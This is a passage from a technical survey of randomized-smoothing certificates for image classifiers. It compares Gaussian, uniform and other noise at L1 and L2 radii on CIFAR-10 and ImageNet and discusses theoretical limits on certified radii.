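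These conversions allow for changes smaller than one brightness step. An L1 budget of 4 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by a third of a step, which an ordinary image file cannot store. If every change is a whole number of steps, squaring that number never makes it smaller, so the L1 size of the total change is at most 255 times the square of its L2 size. An L1 radius of 4 then covers L2 changes up to √(4/255), or 0.125, for an image of any size. This is more than the general conversion gives, but still a small fraction of 4.

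L1 and L2 certificates can cover different changes to the same image. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by one step (1/255) has an L2 size of 0.22 and an L1 size of 12. Turning one black pixel white has an L2 size of 1.73 and an L1 size of 3. If the image has a certified L2 radius of 0.5 and a certified L1 radius of 4, it is safe from both changes, but only the L2 certificate covers the brightening and only the L1 certificate covers the pixel change.

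Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that an attacker can defeat a certificate by attacking in a norm it doesn't cover. They give the same conversion between norms, but recommend designing the certificate for the expected attack instead of relying on converted radii.

### Gaussian noise at L1 radii

A fair comparison of two types of noise uses the same norm for both. Gaussian noise certifies the same radius in L1 as in L2, and no larger L1 radius can be certified from p alone. Every published certified L2 accuracy for Gaussian noise is therefore also a certified L1 accuracy at the same radius.

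Yang and colleagues compared the noise types in this way and found that uniform noise performed significantly better than Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they published the Gaussian results only as graphs. Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian results on ImageNet can be used instead, because both groups used a ResNet-50 and almost the same procedure.

| L1 radius (ImageNet) | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
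|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 48% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 40% | 49% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 26% | 42% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 19% | 33% |

Uniform noise scores 6 points higher than Gaussian noise at radius 0.5 and 23 points higher at radius 2.0. The noise levels tested may explain some of the gap at large radii, since Cohen and colleagues tested Gaussian noise only up to σ = 1.0, while Yang and colleagues tested uniform noise up to 3.5.

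Because pixel values are bounded, the 19 percent certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reported at an L2 radius of 2 also holds at an L1 radius of 4. Uniform noise achieved 25 percent at that L1 radius without using the bounds.

The CIFAR-10 numbers come from *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* by Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023). They argue for comparing classifiers at equal ordinary accuracy instead of equal σ, because users care how much accuracy they give up for robustness. They measure the average certified radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero.

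| Noise | σ | Ordinary accuracy | Average L1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 76.4% | 0.430 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 86.4% | 0.331 |
| Uniform | 1.0 | 75.2% | 0.967 |

Uniform noise gives more than twice the average certified radius of Gaussian noise when it is widened until the two classifiers are about equally accurate. At equal σ, Gaussian noise seems better because about 40 percent of images have a Gaussian radius of at least 0.5, while the limit for uniform noise with σ = 0.25 is 0.43. However, the uniform classifier is also ten percentage points more accurate in that comparison.

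The ten-point gap also bears on whether the shape of the noise affects p, which Yang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues disagree about. Nandi and colleagues used the same architecture and dataset as Kumar and colleagues, but their result supports Yang and colleagues.

### Gaussian L2 results from 2019 to 2026

When Cohen and colleagues published their results, smoothing was the only certified defense that worked on full-size ImageNet images. One of their ImageNet classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49 percent at an L2 radius of 0.5 and an ordinary accuracy of 67 percent. Another had a certified accuracy of 12 percent at radius 3 and an ordinary accuracy of 44 percent. On CIFAR-10, their 110-layer network did better at every radius than the strongest earlier method they tested, which certified a smaller network without random noise.

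Later work kept the Gaussian certificate but replaced the base classifier. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues combined existing diffusion models with large image classifiers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* starts from the same components. For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model has 50 million parameters and the classifier has 87 million. For ImageNet, they have 552 million and 305 million, respectively. Both classifiers were also trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images. Yang and colleagues' networks had about 2 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and 26 million for ImageNet, and their ordinary training used no extra images.

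*Dual Randomized Smoothing* addresses the problem that no single noise level works well at every radius. With σ = 0.25, the CIFAR-10 diffusion classifier certified 57.0 percent of images at an L2 radius of 0.5 but none at radius 1. With σ = 1.0, it certified 32.2 and 19.3 percent. The new method chooses the noise level separately for each image, using two votes:

1. A smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list. Its own certified radius is a distance within which that choice stays the same.
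2. A second smoothed classifier labels the image using the chosen σ, and has a certified radius of its own.

The final radius is the smaller of the two radii, and the allowed failure probability is split between them. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 seconds for one vote. The proof should also work for uniform or splitting noise with L1 radii, because within the final radius the method behaves like an ordinary smoothed classifier with a fixed noise level.

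The table shows ImageNet results for L2 and L1 side by side. The diffusion column gives the better result from two fixed noise levels at each radius, whereas the next column gives results for a single classifier.

| Radius (ImageNet) | L2: Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | L2: diffusion, fixed σ | L2: *Dual Randomized Smoothing* | L1: uniform noise, stability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 60.6% | 60% |
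| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 48.0% | 55% |
| 1.5 | – | 34.8% | 33.6% | 51% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 24.0% | 17.0% | 48% |

The diffusion results used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000, which lowers them slightly. Multiscale, another method that adapts the noise to the image, was a little ahead at radius 2.0, with 25.2 percent.

The first two L2 columns use the same norm and type of noise, so most of the difference between them comes from better networks and more training data. These added about 15 points at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, and 5 points at 2.0. Switching from Gaussian to uniform noise, with networks from 2019 and 2020, added 6, 12 and 23 points to L1 accuracy at the same radii. Better networks and data therefore helped more than the change of noise at the two smaller radii, but less at 2.0.

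A Gaussian L2 certificate also holds in L1, so the diffusion classifier's 64.4 percent is an L1 result too. It is higher than the 60 percent that Yang and colleagues achieved at radius 0.5 with stability training, even though Gaussian noise is the weaker choice for L1. A uniform-noise classifier with equally large networks would probably do even better.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was lower for Gaussian noise in L2 than for uniform noise in L1, even though the Gaussian results used much larger networks. The best fixed-σ diffusion results were 57.0 percent at an L2 radius of 0.5, 28.6 percent at 1.0 and 4.9 percent at 2.0. With uniform noise, networks about one-sixtieth the size reached 70, 59 and 43 percent at L1 radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0.

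Gaussian noise certifies over half of CIFAR-10 images against the customary L2 budget of 0.5, but even the widest splitting noise tested so far cannot certify any image against the L1 budget of 12. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that L1 robustness is closer to being solved than L2 robustness.

The dataset also affects these figures. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* reports 92.0 percent accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.25 on MNIST's handwritten digits, 2.2 points more than the best earlier method it tested. Lin and colleagues report high L2 accuracies for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, but these are no more valid as certificates than their L1 figures.

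### Certifying one classifier in both norms

Nandi and colleagues tried to protect a single network against both L1 and L2 changes. They trained it on noise made by adding a Gaussian and a uniform random number to each pixel value. A penalty kept its outputs under this mixture close to its outputs under each type of noise alone. To certify an image, they took one vote under Gaussian noise and another under uniform noise, then combined them:

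- If both votes choose the same class, the classifier returns it and claims the larger of the two radii in each norm.
- If one vote is too close to call, the classifier uses the other vote and its radii.
- If the votes choose different classes, or both are too close to call, the classifier abstains.

Adding the uniform vote barely changes the L2 radius, as expected from the conversion between norms. In one test with the same network, it raised the average L1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783 but left the average L2 radius at 0.742.

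The next table compares classifiers with ordinary accuracies near 75 percent. Consistency training penalizes differences between the network's outputs on several noisy copies of an image. The L2 figure for uniform noise alone is converted from its L1 radius.

| Classifier (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary accuracy | Average L1 radius | Average L2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 74.3% | 0.455 | 0.455 |
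| Gaussian, consistency training | 74.4% | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Combined votes | 74.5% | 0.577 | 0.556 |
| Uniform alone | 75.2% | 0.967 | 0.017 |

The combined classifier does slightly better than the best Gaussian one in both norms, but its average L1 radius is 40 percent smaller than with uniform noise alone. Its uniform vote used σ = 0.25 and so could not certify an L1 radius above 0.43. Any larger radius had to come from the Gaussian vote.

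The combined radii also give a weaker guarantee than an ordinary certificate, because the classifier may abstain within them. Suppose both votes choose the same class, with an L1 radius of 2 for the uniform vote and 0.5 for the Gaussian vote. An L1 change of 1.5 cannot alter the uniform winner, but it could alter the Gaussian one. If it did, the votes would disagree and the classifier would abstain. To guarantee the same answer, the classifier would have to report the smaller of the two radii, which in L2 is close to zero.

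A more serious problem arises near the edge of the larger radius, where the sampled uniform vote may be too close to call. The classifier would then follow the Gaussian vote, even if that vote had switched to another class. Abstaining whenever either vote is too close to call would prevent this but would reduce accuracy somewhat.

Nandi and colleagues credit Croce and Hein with earlier certificates for several norms that do not use randomized smoothing.

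### Why larger images do not bring larger radii

Kumar and colleagues' limit on uniform noise in L2 comes from an attack that shifts every value of the image by the same amount ε. The cubes of noisy images around the original and the shifted image then overlap in a fraction (1 − ε/2λ)^d of their volume. Once this fraction falls below one half, most of the votes can change, and the certificate fails even if p is 1. This happens before ε reaches 2λ/d, so an L2 change smaller than 2λ/√d is enough.

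To certify an L2 radius of 0.5, uniform noise would therefore need σ above 8 on CIFAR-10 and above 56 on ImageNet. The corresponding L1 limit is 2λ, regardless of image size. The proof also shows that converting an L1 radius to L2 loses little. When p is 1, the conversion gives λ/√d, and for large images the attack rules out any L2 radius above about 1.39λ/√d.

For other noise, Kumar and colleagues assume that each value receives independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution and that the certificate uses only the probabilities of the top two classes. If the runner-up has all the remaining probability, the L2 radius cannot exceed

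σ/√(2(1 − p)).

At p = 0.9 this upper bound is 2.24σ, while Gaussian noise certifies 1.28σ. For a given σ and p, the same L2 bound applies to all noise of this kind, whatever the image size. For L1, the argument gives only a weak limit because the bound grows with √d.

Yang and colleagues' theorem covers both norms and does not require independent noise. It concerns a method of adding noise that meets two conditions:

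1. If a class has at least ½ + s of the vote at one image, it keeps at least half at every image within a distance ε.
2. For any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier has vote shares that differ by at least ℓ.

The first condition sets the certified radius, and the second prevents the noise from hiding everything. If s/ℓ is below a fixed constant, then in both L1 and L2

ε ≤ K · (s/ℓ)^(1/4),

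where K does not depend on the image size. Roughly, if a step of length ε can barely change the vote, then neither can the 1/ε steps that lead from one input to another at a distance of 1. The theorem does not give values for the constants, so it cannot tell us how close current radii are to the limit.

The second condition keeps the distance at 1 however large the image is. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 image produces a 56-by-56 image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger image can tolerate four times as much noise for the same p, which makes its certified radius four times larger. This is consistent with the theorem, because noise that keeps growing with the image eventually hides the difference between inputs that are 1 apart.

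The larger radius is also less impressive than it seems. The same visible change covers 16 times as many pixels in the larger image, which makes it 4 times larger in L2 and 16 times larger in L1. A fourfold increase in the radius matches this growth in L2 but not in L1. Against changes to a fixed number of pixels, however, the larger radius is a real gain in both norms.

Kumar and colleagues tested Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images at 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side and found that p tended to rise with resolution at a fixed noise level σ. But at the same σ, the certified radius for a typical ImageNet image was not much larger than for a typical CIFAR-10 image, probably because ImageNet's 1,000 classes are harder to tell apart.

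Kumar and colleagues suggest noise that adapts to the input, but Yang and colleagues' theorem already covers noise that differs between images. Yang and colleagues instead propose learning more about the base classifier than p. An algorithm by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues does this by measuring many statistics of the classifier's outputs, but it is about 100 times slower than certificates that use only p. The other route is to use the votes for all the classes together. The theorem is for two classes, and it applies to current multi-class certificates because they consider only the top two, so a certificate that used all the votes might exceed the limit.
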